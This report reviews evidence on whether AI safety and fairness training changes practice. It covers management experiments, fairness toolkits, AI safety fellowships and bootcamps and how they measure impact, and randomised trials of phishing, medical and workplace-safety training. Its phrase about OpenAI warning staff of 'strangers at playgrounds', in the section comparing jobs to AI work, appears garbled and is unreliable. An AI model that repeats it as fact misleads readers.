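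VentureBeat also missed this distinction in the findings, and later corrected the headline and text of its article to explain that individuals were about equally biased whatever their gender or ethnicity. An employer who read only the first version might have targeted training at the wrong people.

### Arguments that turned managers against AI

Managers as well as engineers help decide whether an AI system goes into use. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) randomly assigned business decision-makers to see different arguments that activists use about the fairness of AI.

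Arguments that algorithmic bias is unavoidable led managers to abandon AI in favour of manual review and to expect more lawsuits and bad publicity. Both effects persisted even when the AI reduced gender and racial disparities, and even when engineers could feasibly have addressed the fairness problems. Arguments that compared AI with the existing process had the opposite effect.

Suppose a firm's recruiters pass over 30% of qualified women and 20% of qualified men, and new hiring software passes over 24% of the women and 20% of the men. The software is biased, but a manager who goes back to the recruiters for that reason widens the gap from 4 percentage points to 10. A course that taught managers only that every algorithm is biased could lead to this decision, and an employer who judged the course by how many systems managers blocked would call it a success.

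Emphasising the faults of the current process instead is no safer. If managers become keener on AI whenever a speaker mentions those faults, they may also adopt a program that is worse than their recruiters. They need to learn to ask for both sets of error rates and compare them. The researchers also tested "scientific veneer", the use of scientific trappings in an argument. It changed what managers did, but it did not favour critics of AI over its supporters. Course designers who fill their slides with citations should therefore expect to influence people whether or not the argument is sound.

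The managers in Cowgill and colleagues' experiment made their decisions soon after reading the arguments. A manager at a real firm would also hear from lawyers, engineers and vendors before giving up a system, so the effects at work could be smaller. Still, this is rare randomised evidence that teaching people about AI risk can lead them to worse decisions by the standard the teaching is meant to serve.

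### Tools that do part of the work

If most engineers won't apply a method they have read about, an employer could give them software that applies it for them. Fairness toolkits do this by providing code for measuring and reducing unfairness, which an engineer can run with a few commands. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) studied whether these toolkits change how people work.

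Balayn and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners with two to 15 years of machine-learning experience, 11 of whom had already used a toolkit called FairLearn and nine another called AIF360. Those who knew a toolkit worked through one model-building task in an hour. The newcomers did one task before a tutorial on one of the toolkits and another after it, which took about two hours in all. The researchers compared the newcomers before and after the tutorial, and also with the experienced users.

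The toolkits made participants more aware of algorithmic fairness and more likely to use methods for it. They did not lead participants to consider other harms, such as data that invades privacy, or whether the system should be built at all. Some participants used the toolkit as a checklist and did not reflect on the limits of what it measures. Balayn and colleagues also found that participants' use of the toolkits depended on the kind of training they had received, their personal traits and their employers' incentives.

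None of these comparisons was randomized. Experienced users had chosen to learn a toolkit, so they probably already cared more about fairness. Newcomers did the second task after practising on the first, and right after a tutorial that made clear what the interviewers were interested in. All 30 participants were unpaid volunteers, many of whom wanted to learn more about algorithmic harms. The study is better evidence of how a toolkit can mislead than of how often it does. A toolkit lets people apply a method they can't explain, whereas engineers in the Columbia trial had an explanation but did not apply the method.

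Other researchers have tried to make risks easier to see when practitioners choose a model. Developers who publish a model usually attach a model card, a page that describes what the model does and its limits. Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *RiskRAG*, examined 450,000 of these cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those repeated text from a set of 2,672 cards word for word. Their tool, also called RiskRAG, searches existing cards and reports of real incidents to draft a risk report for a particular model and its likely uses.

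In a preliminary study, 50 developers had to argue for adopting a model in hiring, and 74% preferred the RiskRAG report to an ordinary model card for the task. In the main study, 38 developers, 40 designers and 37 media professionals chose between two similar models for tasks in the media industry. Participants in all three professions gave better arguments for their choice and decided more cautiously with the RiskRAG report.

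The arguments count to some extent as a practice outcome, because choosing a model and justifying the choice is real work. Caution is harder to interpret. The managers who abandoned a fairer system were also being cautious, and because the task had no correct answer, the study can't show whether the extra care led to better choices. All three professions moved in the same direction, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to give everybody the same document, but with about 40 people in each, the study could not rule out sizeable differences between them.

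*RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) takes a similar approach with newer material. The tool matches a proposed product with past incidents involving similar AI systems, from a collection of 2,034, and suggests how each failure might recur. Twenty-one people familiar with AI used it to assess a product. Their diagrams and spoken accounts suggested that they considered a wider range of risks, relied more on evidence from incidents and worked in a more structured way. But the study had no comparison group that spent the same time assessing the product without the tool, and people may think of more risks simply because they spend an hour on the task.

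Tang and colleagues also report that their method of ranking incidents beat a simpler one in 86.2% of comparisons. A language model did most of the judging, and people checked a sample. The figure measures the quality of the recommendations, not whether users judge risks better.

Practitioners who assess risks well while using RiskRAG or RiskLens may have learned something, or may only be repeating a good list the tool gave them. An evaluator could test this by asking them to assess an unfamiliar product a month later without the tool, and comparing their assessments with those of people who had never used it. The difference matters less to an employer who will always supply the tool, provided that people notice when its list is incomplete.

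## Courses that prepare people for AI safety work

Courses that prepare people for AI safety work take between 30 hours and three months, whereas the engineers in the Columbia trial received a reminder or a short paper. Organisers judge these courses mostly by where graduates end up working. This doesn't measure how well graduates practise safety, since someone can join a safety team and do poor work there. Job placement is still a reasonable measure for a course meant to bring people into the field, provided the organisers can work out how many would have joined anyway.

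### What the programmes offer and report

BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* describes a free 30-hour online course that participants take over six days or six weeks. For each session, they read and write for two to three hours, then join a two-hour video discussion with about eight others, led by an expert. BlueDot also introduces promising participants to employers and gives some of them small grants, so a graduate may get a new job more because of an introduction than because of the teaching.

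BlueDot reports that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022 and that hundreds of them now work on making AI go well, which would be between 2% and 10%. It has also claimed that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't define such a role or say how many graduates the percentage is based on. The two claims are consistent only if "impactful roles" covers many more jobs than the first claim does, or if the 25% comes from a selected group of courses.

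Jones (2024), in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective*, explains that BlueDot relies on indirect measures such as attendance, ratings and projects because its real aim, a positive effect on the world's most important problems, is slow to appear and hard to attribute to a course. In the June 2024 round, 28% of participants submitted a project that judges rated as high quality, up from 15% in March. Project quality is closer to a practice outcome than satisfaction scores are. However, BlueDot had changed the project phase in several ways at once and had begun to recruit judges more formally, so part of the rise may come from different marking. Jones's impression was that participants picked up knowledge very well, but that most went only from poor to okay at telling good research ideas from bad ones.

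ML4Good runs eight-day residential bootcamps and pays all the costs, with one track for technical people and another for those heading into policy, strategy or operations. A bootcamp gets 130 to 150 applicants for about 20 places and costs about €30,000, or €1,500 per participant. Carolina Oliveira, who used to work there, told Gergő Gaspar that the founder had tried hackathons, online courses, talks and a bootcamp, and that the bootcamp was the most cost-effective way to get people to commit to AI safety full time. But people who will give up eight days are probably more committed already than people who will sit through a talk, which could explain the result even if the bootcamp taught them nothing more.

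MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is a selective research fellowship. According to MATS, fellows in the summer 2026 round worked with a mentor for 12 weeks and received a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing. About 2,200 people applied for some 120 places. MATS reports that 80% of alumni who graduated before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, and 10% have co-founded start-ups in the field.

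In a voluntary survey in the third quarter of 2025, MATS alumni reported what had helped them. Increased research or technical skill had 32 mentions, a stronger résumé 30, professional connections 24 and a mentor's reference 21. In an unsigned analysis, MATS concludes that people named skill less often than connections and credentials, which is true only if the last three are added together. The distinction between skill and the other benefits matters because a better résumé or reference may only move one applicant ahead of another for the same job. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and it treats the results as an upper bound on the fellowship's impact.

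AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on research projects, has run since 2018 on $60,000 to $300,000 a year. It commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full, including the least flattering estimate. The assessors pointed out that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so participants who seemed to move quickly into the field may not have needed the camp to do so.

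### An audit of 17 programmes

In 2026 an evaluation specialist who was new to AI safety reviewed what 17 training programmes publish about their results. The programmes included BlueDot, MATS and AI Safety Camp, but not ML4Good. The specialist used AI to find the claims, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What the programme publishes | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group of any kind, including a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
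| Outcome measures that it fixed before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

The audit covers only public evidence. According to MATS, the funder Coefficient Giving has investigated the fellowship's impact in detail several times without releasing the results. The zero in the top row means that an outsider deciding whether to fund or copy one of these programmes has no comparison to inspect. It doesn't show that nobody has studied the programmes or that they fail.

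MATS was one of the more open programmes, and its evidence shows the limits of self-report. In an alumni survey with a 46% response rate, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The total doesn't show how many people gave each answer, though the two are very different. 30% also said they would have taken part without any stipend. The auditor takes this as a sign that they would have entered the field anyway, in which case the fellowship's results may reflect its skill at selecting people. That is plausible, but willingness to work unpaid is evidence of motivation, and a motivated person could still have lacked a mentor without MATS.

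### How 31% becomes 6%

BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* gives the fullest public count for a single cohort. The course received 450 applications and accepted 342 people, at a cost of £440 each. The organisers judged from application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. In January 2024 they surveyed the alumni, searched public profiles and blogs, and counted 123 who were working on AI safety more or less full time.

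| Question | People | Share of the 342 | Cost per person counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many work on AI safety now? | 123 | 36% | £1,200 |
| How many more is that than at the start? | 105 | 31% | £1,400 |
| How many of the 105 had shown no interest in such a career when they applied? | 20 | 6% | £7,500 |

Crediting the course with 31% assumes that nobody would have moved into the field without it. But 85 of the 105 had said in their applications that they wanted to work on AI safety and had tentative plans to do so. ChatGPT also came out between the two counts, and interest in AI risk grew with it. Based on their survey answers, BlueDot credits the course with helping the 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them, not with bringing them into the field.

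The 6% depends on the organisers' reading of 20 people's plans and survey answers. In the body of the analysis they say they believe "most of the 20" would not be in AI safety without the course, but in the conclusion they count all 20. If "most" means 15, the share is 4%. It could be lower still, because people curious enough to apply for an alignment course might have entered the field another way. It could also be much higher, because plenty of people with tentative career plans drop them. If the course kept 20 of the 85 from giving up, its effect was about 12%.

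The organisers did not reliably know who attended in 2022, so all these percentages, like the effect of being offered a place, are based on everyone the course accepted.

The organisers could have narrowed the range by checking how many of the 108 applicants they turned down had moved into AI safety by 2024. If 16 of them (15%) had, the course's effect would be about 31 − 15 = 16 percentage points, and probably less, since the rejected applicants were presumably weaker candidates on average.

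### Lotteries, cut-offs and near misses

The cleanest design is a lottery among applicants near the admission cut-off. Organisers admit their clear favourites, reject the clearly unsuitable, and draw lots among the rest for the remaining places. This creates a randomised trial limited to people whose admission was in doubt. The World Bank's *Decoding Bootcamps*, a randomised trial of a coding bootcamp in Medellín, is a precedent for testing a short career course this way.

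There is some evidence that a programme would lose little by choosing among applicants near the cut-off by lottery. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, part of the same unsigned analysis, tested how well application data predicted the ratings that mentors later gave their fellows. The data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. The analysis calls fine ranking within the top fifth "largely guesswork". It covers only people who were admitted, and application data predict less within such a similar group than they would among all applicants. However, applicants near a cut-off are also similar to one another, so the data may predict little there too.

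Suppose MATS chose 60 of 120 borderline applicants by lottery, and half of those not chosen went into AI safety anyway. Chance alone could easily make the share entering the field 18 percentage points higher or lower among those chosen. Pooling three rounds would cut that to about 10 points. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so it could do this within a year, but a bootcamp with 20 places would need partners to reach that size quickly.

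Comparing lottery winners with losers also measures the full effect of training only if the losers don't get the same training later. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. If many losers get a place in the next round, the study compares people trained now with people trained a few months later, and the difference between the groups shrinks. Researchers should still count these people as lottery losers and report how many there were.

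Some people find it unfair that a strong candidate could lose a place by lot. Organisers could publish the rules beforehand and give the losers a certificate stating that they had qualified. The certificate would give losers part of the résumé benefit that many MATS alumni mention, so any remaining difference in outcomes between winners and losers would come mostly from the teaching, the mentors and the connections. The trial would then be a better test of whether the training itself works.

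Where nobody will accept a lottery, a cut-off comparison can use the admission scores that programmes already hold. (Statisticians call it a regression discontinuity design.) The evaluator plots each applicant's later outcome against the score, fits a line on each side of the cut-off, and measures the jump between them:

effect at the cut-off = expected outcome just above it − expected outcome just below it

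Suppose the admission cut-off is a score of 70, and each extra point is associated with a one-percentage-point higher chance of working in AI safety. Of applicants just below the cut-off, 40% end up in the field, compared with 52% of those just above it, so the effect of admission is 12 percentage points. If admitted applicants average 80 and rejected ones 50, comparing the two groups gives 62% against 20%. That gap is 42 percentage points, 30 of which come from differences between the candidates.

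The method assumes that nothing else changes at the cut-off and that reviewers don't nudge their favourites over it. It also needs the score to decide admission, which makes it hard to apply to MATS. MATS used a central score to select about 600 applicants for a final stage, where mentors ranked candidates. MATS (2026), the overview of the selection analysis, reports that mentors almost never ranked anyone near the bottom of the 600, so applicants just above and just below that cut-off both had almost no chance of a place. A usable comparison would have to pair the last person each mentor accepted with the first one they put on the waiting list, and combine these pairs across mentors and years. BlueDot could apply the method much more directly, because by 2024 it was scoring applications automatically against fixed criteria.

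The simplest option is to follow up rejected applicants who came close and compare them with the people who got in. This assumes that the two groups would have fared alike without the programme, which is only roughly true and makes the course look more effective than it is. The closer the rejected applicants were to admission, the smaller the error. Including all rejected applicants would make the comparison much worse, because people with stronger applications tend to do better later. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that, given one fellow who later published and one who did not, a model using application data could identify which was which about 75% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because the model was tested on the same small cohorts used to build it.

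The auditor proposes counting who works full time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, using public sources such as LinkedIn. The people counting should not know which applicants were admitted, and they should search for every applicant in the same way. BlueDot's method of adding an alumni survey to public profiles would find safety work that isn't publicly listed among graduates but miss it among rejected applicants. Past applicants gave their details for an admission decision, so programmes need either their consent or a documented legal basis for the new use.

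### The programmes' replies

A member of MATS's staff answered the audit by arguing that the fellowship exists to speed up careers, and that it can succeed even if its fellows would have entered the field anyway. This is a fair aim, and it is just as testable, by comparing how long fellows and applicants who narrowly missed selection take to reach their first safety job. The existing evidence is modest. In the MATS survey, 10% of alumni reported that the fellowship had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months.

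MATS also objects to lotteries for practical reasons. Its mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and it fears that they would leave if it sent them people they had not picked. Results take six to 18 months to show, and the staff member expects artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people across most kinds of work, within a few years, which would make every cohort important. As the auditor replied, none of these objections applies to a comparison of past cohorts, because it would not affect mentors and enough time has already passed for results to show. Even a lottery could let mentors choose their fellows if it only decided between candidates whom a mentor had rated equally good.

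The objection that the best few participants matter most is harder to answer. Someone who selects participants for ML4Good expects the top three in a group of 15 to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and comparisons near the cut-off don't measure the effect on those three. The auditor replies that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so a programme may make the most difference for applicants near the cut-off. Neither side has data. A funder can use a cut-off comparison to decide whether to pay for 70 places instead of 60, but not whether the programme should exist. A lottery among the very best applicants would measure the effect on them, but that is the lottery organisers are least likely to accept.

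Evaluating these programmes is worthwhile because one that achieved nothing would still use up mentors' time, and MATS, one of the programmes, describes strong mentors as much rarer than strong fellows. One commenter disagreed, arguing that evaluation is a waste because the programmes plainly work and at worst do no harm.

The audit has already led ML4Good to publish an impact assessment that it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment gives the alumni survey's response rate, an estimate for people who did not respond and the full cost per outcome. ML4Good chose its measures before surveying alumni. The assessment has no comparison group yet, but ML4Good aims to add one for its next cohort. MATS said it was working on an updated impact analysis.

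Even a perfect lottery would not show whether fellowship graduates take jobs that other people would have filled. Suppose 60 winners and 60 losers compete for 60 jobs. Without the fellowship, each group would get 30. With it, the winners get 40 and the losers 20, so the trial shows a gain of 33 percentage points even though the field employs no more people than before. This is a practical concern because, by one estimate, research fellowships will produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, while the field is short mainly of senior mentors and experienced managers. Evaluators can check for it by asking hiring managers who else was on the final list when they hired a graduate, and what the managers would have done if the graduate had not applied.

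## What randomised trials of training in other workplaces show

The AI safety programmes in the 2026 audit have not published results with a comparison group, but employers in other industries have randomly assigned staff to receive safety training or go without it. These trials cover phishing, medical practice, workplace injuries and productivity. Almost none of the participants build AI systems, so how far a result applies to AI practitioners depends on how similar their work is.

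### Phishing training at a hospital system

Phishing emails pose as messages from a colleague or a familiar company to get people to reveal a password or open a harmful file. Many employers test their staff by sending them simulated phishing emails. Anyone who clicks lands on a page that explains the mistake, a method the industry calls embedded training. Most employers can't tell whether the page helps, because everyone who clicks sees it.

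*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses a trial of 19,789 employees in five groups at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre. Between January and October 2023, each employee got eight fake phishing emails, one in each active month. People who clicked saw one of four training pages, or an ordinary error message if they were in the control group.

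Averaged over the ten emails, about 13.8% of the control group clicked, against 12.0% of the trained groups, a gap of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. A statistical model that adjusted for the email, the month and each person's earlier clicks estimated 9.5% lower odds of clicking for trained staff, which would be a gap of just over one point. Chance is an unlikely explanation with so many people, but the effect is tiny beside the differences between emails. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake password reset, while 30.8% clicked on a fake change to the vacation policy.

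If an attacker sends one email to ten employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks is 77% at the control group's rate and 72% at the trained groups' rate. With 50 recipients, it is above 99% at either rate.

One reason for the small effect is that staff barely looked at the training. More than half of the visits to a training page ended within 10 seconds, and staff completed only 24% of the sessions. Ho and colleagues found no sign that people had grown tired of the pages, since the completion rate was 23% the first time and 24% on later occasions. Embedded training also misses most people, because staff see a page only if they click, and typically about 10% clicked on any given email. Over the eight months, 56% clicked at least once, including hundreds who had passed the first seven tests.

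UC San Diego Health also requires every employee to take an online security course once a year. Staff take it at different times, so Ho and colleagues could check whether people who had finished it recently clicked less than those who had finished it long ago. They found no significant relationship. This could mean that the course has no benefit or that its benefit never fades, and the study had no untrained group to distinguish the two. But earlier studies found that scores on security quizzes fall back within months, so a permanent benefit is the less likely explanation. Employers who plan to meet the AI Act's literacy duty with a yearly online module should take this result seriously, because the format is almost the same.

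### A trial in which trained staff did worse

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports on a study at a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. Over 15 months from July 2019, the company sent eight fake phishing emails to each of 14,733 randomly chosen employees. Half would see a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password, and the other half would not.

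The half with training took 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the 2,155 taken by the half without. The rates per email sent were 4.6% and 3.7%. People were randomly assigned to see the page or not, so the result can't come from careless people getting more training.

Staff may have misunderstood the page. The researchers sent a questionnaire to 1,000 randomly chosen participants and got 151 complete answers. Of the respondents who remembered the page, 43% said seeing it had made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have believed a security filter had just saved them from a real attack, but with so few answers this is only a reasonable guess.

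Other evidence of harm is weaker. Among hospital staff whose training was a page to read, the odds of clicking on a later email were 18.5% higher for each extra training session completed. But only people who keep clicking can complete several sessions, and adjusting for earlier clicks may not fully account for this. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. It used the records of 19,341 university staff over 17 campaigns. Of those who had clicked on one email, 20% clicked on the next, compared with 9% of those who had not. After adjusting for past behaviour and stable differences between people, the paper estimated that a click and the page after it raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Everyone who clicked saw a page, so the estimate doesn't separate the effect of the training from the effect of having clicked.

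In a later six-week trial, the ETH Zurich group behind the 15-month trial tested 4,554 employees with three fake emails (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*). This time embedded training reduced later mistakes, but a message that only warned employees of consequences if they failed again worked at least as well. Few people read the training material, and even the most susceptible employees told interviewers that it contained nothing new or useful. Lain and colleagues concluded that the benefit came from the reminder. Similarly, in the Columbia trial, a short reminder made engineers' programs more accurate, and most engineers did not follow the technical paper.

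These trials differ on whether embedded training helps or harms, but in the two largest the effect was within two percentage points of zero. All three employers already ran phishing training before their trial, so the trials measure what another page adds for people who have probably met the subject before. A first course on a subject new to staff might achieve more.

The 15-month trial also found that warning banners cut the same employees' dangerous actions by about two-thirds. The company put a banner on the fake emails for two-thirds of the participants, again chosen at random. People who saw a short warning took 998 dangerous actions and people who saw a detailed one took 893, against 2,994 in a group of the same size with no warning. The banners appeared only on the fake emails, so staff may have learned that a banner meant a test. In ordinary use, some banners would appear on harmless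 messages and people might start to ignore them. Even if the effect were much smaller in ordinary use, it could still be substantial.

### Why a before-and-after figure can look so much better

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) makes the far more optimistic claim that regular fake emails with immediate feedback cut employees' susceptibility to phishing by 52% within six to eight months. The researchers allocated groups at random and modelled the results month by month, but they acknowledge that this did not rule out every other possible cause, such as hiring. New employees made up less than 10% of the workforce when they joined but accounted for about a quarter of successful phishing, so if most hiring happened at the start of the year, susceptibility would fall even without training.

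The choice of emails matters even more. At the hospital, 31.0% of the control group clicked on the vacation email and 1.6% on the password reset. If the hospital had sent the vacation email in January and the password reset in October, clicks would have fallen by about 95% among staff who had received no embedded training. An employer whose click rate falls over a year of simulated phishing should check whether the later emails were easier to recognise.

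### Courses for doctors and nurses

Health professionals resemble AI practitioners more than most office staff do, because they are highly trained and make judgements that others find hard to check. Most keep up to date through courses, conferences and workshops. *Continuing education meetings and workshops* (Forsetlund, O'Brien and colleagues, 2021), a Cochrane systematic review, covers 215 studies of such meetings with more than 28,000 health professionals.

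The main measure was compliance with desired practice, meaning how often professionals do what the course recommends. In 65 comparisons with a yes-or-no outcome, meetings raised compliance by an average of 6.8 percentage points (median 4) compared with no intervention.

The 95% confidence interval of 6.6 to 7.0 points describes only the average of these trials. The spread between trials is a better guide to the effect at another hospital. The middle half of the comparisons had effects between 0.3 and 13 points, so a quarter showed almost no gain, or a loss.

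In another 28 comparisons, which measured practice on a continuous scale, the average improvement was 44%. This is a relative change, so it can reflect a small absolute gain. A doctor who goes from two recommended checks a month to three has improved by 50%.

Patient outcomes improved less than practice did. In the review's previous edition, the median gain was 6 points in practice and 3 points in patient outcomes, according to SUPPORT Summaries (2016), a digest of reviews for health-service decision makers. The middle half of the patient-outcome results ranged from 0.1 to 4 points. Several studies combined the meetings with reminders, feedback reports or other help, so some of the gain may have come from those.

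The earlier edition also found that meetings did not appear to work for complex behaviours. This suggests that similar training may not work well for AI safety, since deciding whether an assistant's permissions are safe is closer to a complex diagnosis than to remembering a vaccination. More encouragingly, better-attended meetings had larger effects, although keen groups may both attend more and improve more.

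### Training against workplace injuries

*A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson, Stephenson and colleagues, 2012) covers randomised trials, published between 1996 and 2007, of training that teaches workers to avoid injury and illness. The search produced 6,469 articles. Twenty trials met the initial criteria, and 14 of these were good enough to use, according to a summary of the first report in the trade journal *Occupational Health at Work* (2010).

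There was strong evidence that training improved the behaviour it targeted. "Strong" describes the quality of the trials and their agreement with each other, not the size of the improvement. The effects on health were small and inconsistent. According to Occupational Health at Work's *OSH training* (2012), the later journal version, which covers 22 papers, found too little evidence to judge the health effects.

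The Institute for Work & Health, the Canadian body that led the review, still recommends training as a way to change behaviour. In its *Training promotes safer practices*, Robson explains that a workplace is a complex system, so changing one part of it rarely has a large effect on injuries. A roofer may learn to clip on a harness every time and still fall because nobody installed an anchor point. Similarly, a bank's developer may learn to limit what an AI assistant is allowed to do, but the platform her employer bought may offer no way to set limits.

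### Factories and a call centre

The largest gains come from training that aimed to make people more productive. In Bengaluru, Shahi Exports, India's largest private garment exporter, gave female sewing workers a course in communication, time management, problem-solving, financial literacy and similar skills. Achyuta Adhvaryu, Namrata Kala and Anant Nyshadham tested it in a randomised trial with 2,703 workers in five factories, according to J-PAL's *Improving Productivity Through Soft Skills Training*. The course ran for two hours a week over 11 months, or about 95 hours at full attendance.

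Trained workers were 12% more productive than untrained ones, Adhvaryu said in the University of Michigan's *Soft skills training boosts productivity*. More of them also stayed with the company. This benefits the employer but complicates the productivity figure, because the trained and untrained workers who remained a year later were no longer quite comparable. The company's net return on its spending was more than 250% nine months after the course ended, according to *What Dolly Kumari learnt*, a newspaper report on the programme in The Morung Express.

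De Grip and Sauermann (2011), in *The effects of training on own and co-worker productivity*, ran a field experiment in the Dutch call centre of a multinational telephone company. Training raised agents' performance by 10% without worsening the service callers received, and untrained teammates also improved slightly. Checking service quality matters in such trials because an agent who rushes callers off the phone will look productive.

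### The results side by side

| Study | People and length | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 hospital staff, 8 monthly emails | Clicks on fake phishing emails | 1.7 points fewer |
| Lain and colleagues (2021) | 14,733 company staff, 15 months | Dangerous actions on fake emails | 1.0 point more |
| Lain and colleagues (2024) | 4,554 company staff, 6 weeks | Clicks and dangerous actions | Fewer, but a bare warning did as well |
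| Forsetlund and colleagues | 215 studies, over 28,000 health professionals | Compliance with desired practice | 6.8 points more on average, median 4 |
| Robson and colleagues | 22 papers | Safe behaviour; injuries and illness | Behaviour better; health unclear |
| Adhvaryu, Kala and Nyshadham (2016), in *The Productivity and Retention Effects of Soft Skills Training* | 2,703 garment workers, about a year | Productivity | 12% higher |
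| de Grip and Sauermann | Agents in one call centre | Performance | 10% higher |

The last two results are relative changes and most of the others are in percentage points, which makes the contrast look sharper than it is. The hospital's 1.7-point fall in the click rate, from 13.8% to 12.0%, is a relative fall of about 12%, as large in proportion as the rise in output among trained sewing workers. But a factory can sell all the extra output, while an attacker may need only one of the roughly 2,400 clicks that an average email to all the hospital's staff would still get.

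The amount of training also differs. A sewing worker could spend 95 hours in class, while the typical hospital employee who clicked spent a few seconds on a web page. Because the hospital staff received so little training, it would be wrong to conclude from these trials that productivity training works and safety training doesn't.

### Which of these jobs resemble AI work

AI practitioners are mostly expert staff, the harms they try to prevent are rare, and they often don't find out whether a decision was a good one. None of the trials took place in a workplace where all three are true.

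The trainees in the medical studies are closest to AI practitioners in expertise, so I would give those studies the most weight in guessing how far a course will change practice. However, medicine has agreed standards that AI work often lacks. A reviewer can check whether a doctor prescribed the recommended drug, but experts may disagree about what makes a good AI evaluation, and a course can't raise compliance with a practice that nobody has defined. An employer can help by writing down what a trained developer should do, for example that any assistant able to move money must be made to ask a person first.

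The injury trials are the closest match to AI safety training in how rarely the harm occurs. A building site can go years without a fatal fall even if its workers behave unsafely, and a company can carelessly release several AI products before one causes an incident. But the hazards on a building site are better known than those of AI, which change with every new model.

Phishing resembles prompt injection in that the harm is rare and the attacker adapts. But clicking on an email takes a second or two of inattention, whereas reviewing a system takes hours of deliberate work. Few of the staff at the hospital or the company were technical specialists, and Lain and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to companies full of software engineers. The phishing trials are most relevant to the security training that AI companies give their own staff, such as OpenAI's warnings about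 strangers at playgrounds, because there too staff have to remember the lesson at an unexpected moment.

Sewing and call-centre work resemble AI safety work least, because supervisors can measure output every day and workers soon see whether a new habit helps. Red teaming is an exception among AI safety jobs, because red teamers can count the flaws they find and often learn within minutes whether an attack worked. A course for red teamers could plausibly produce gains more like those in the call centre, provided that someone checks that the extra flaws are serious.

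### Do effects shrink on the way from knowledge to harm?

Several findings fit the common claim that training improves knowledge a lot, behaviour less and final results least. A 2007 meta-analysis of 31 studies of medical education, summarised in *Effective in-service training design and delivery*, found a medium effect on knowledge and small effects on doctors' performance and patients' outcomes. The earlier edition of the Cochrane review found improvements of 6 percentage points in professional practice and 3 in patients' outcomes. Training to prevent injuries improves behaviour but has no clear effect on health.

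Each of these comparisons is weaker than it looks, because much of the evidence compares trials that measured one outcome with trials that measured another, and the two groups may have tested different courses on different people. The Cochrane figures show the problem. If a course leads six more patients in every 100 to get a treatment that helps one in ten of those who get it, 0.6 patients in 100 benefit. A gain of 3 points would require a treatment that helps half of those who get it, and few do. The two medians probably come from different sets of trials, so the ratio between them doesn't measure how much of the gain in practice reaches patients.

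The injury review can't rank the effects either. There were too few good trials to draw a conclusion about health or knowledge, although the published trials showed large gains in knowledge.

Effects on rare harm are also much harder to detect than effects on behaviour. Suppose a course improves both behaviour and safety by a fifth, so that the share of workers who follow a procedure rises from 50% to 60% and the share injured in a year falls from 3% to 2.4%. A trial needs just under 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change in behaviour at the usual standard of statistical significance. It needs more than 11,000 in each group to have the same chance of detecting the change in injuries. A reviewer of ordinary-sized trials will therefore find clear effects on behaviour and unclear ones on harm, even where training improved both equally.

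Part of the gap between training's effect on knowledge and its effect on behaviour comes from how much effort people put into the training. Most of the studies in which phishing training raised quiz scores or helped people pick out fake emails took place in laboratories, and in one of them volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material. Staff at work closed the page, which Ho and colleagues suggest is one reason why the laboratory results look so much better than their own. An employer who gets people to complete a course may therefore lose less of the training's effect than the gap between the two kinds of study implies.

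Behaviour can also change without a gain in knowledge. In the six-week trial, employees made fewer mistakes after a warning that taught them nothing, and in the 15-month trial, employees who had more information made more mistakes. A knowledge test at the end of a course would not have detected either effect.

The claim is still a sensible default, because a gain can be lost in more ways than it can grow. But the trials here don't establish how much of the gain is lost at each step. The proper test would be one trial that measures all three outcomes in the same people, and that is missing. *What Are the Effects of Teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)?*, an overview of systematic reviews, reports gains in knowledge and skills, but none of the reviews had found any study of what the professionals then did in practice.

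An employer could reasonably expect a good course to increase how often staff follow a recommended practice by about 4 to 7 percentage points, though it may have no effect. If 50 of every 100 launches have a proper risk assessment now, 54 to 57 would have one after the course. A supplier who promises 30 more per 100 should have a randomised trial to support that claim.

### How long the gains last

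Ho and colleagues review earlier research in which employees' security quiz scores improved straight after training but returned to their starting level within four to five months. In one study, the gain was gone after a month. The overview of evidence-based medicine similarly reports that health professionals learned to ask better clinical questions but had lost the improvement a year later, though only one study followed them that long.

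Changes in practice may last longer. According to SUPPORT Summaries, the trials in the earlier Cochrane edition had a median follow-up of six months, ranging from 14 days to two years. The typical gain of 6 points therefore does not just reflect enthusiasm in the week after a course. Adhvaryu and colleagues report that the Indian sewing workers kept some of their gains long after the programme ended.

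One likely reason for the difference is practice. A sewing worker who has learned to plan her time can use the skill every day, while an employee who has learned to spot a fake invoice may not see one for months. By that reasoning, developers should remember how to limit an assistant's permissions if they do it weekly, and forget how to run a review they do only once a year. None of these trials tested this directly.

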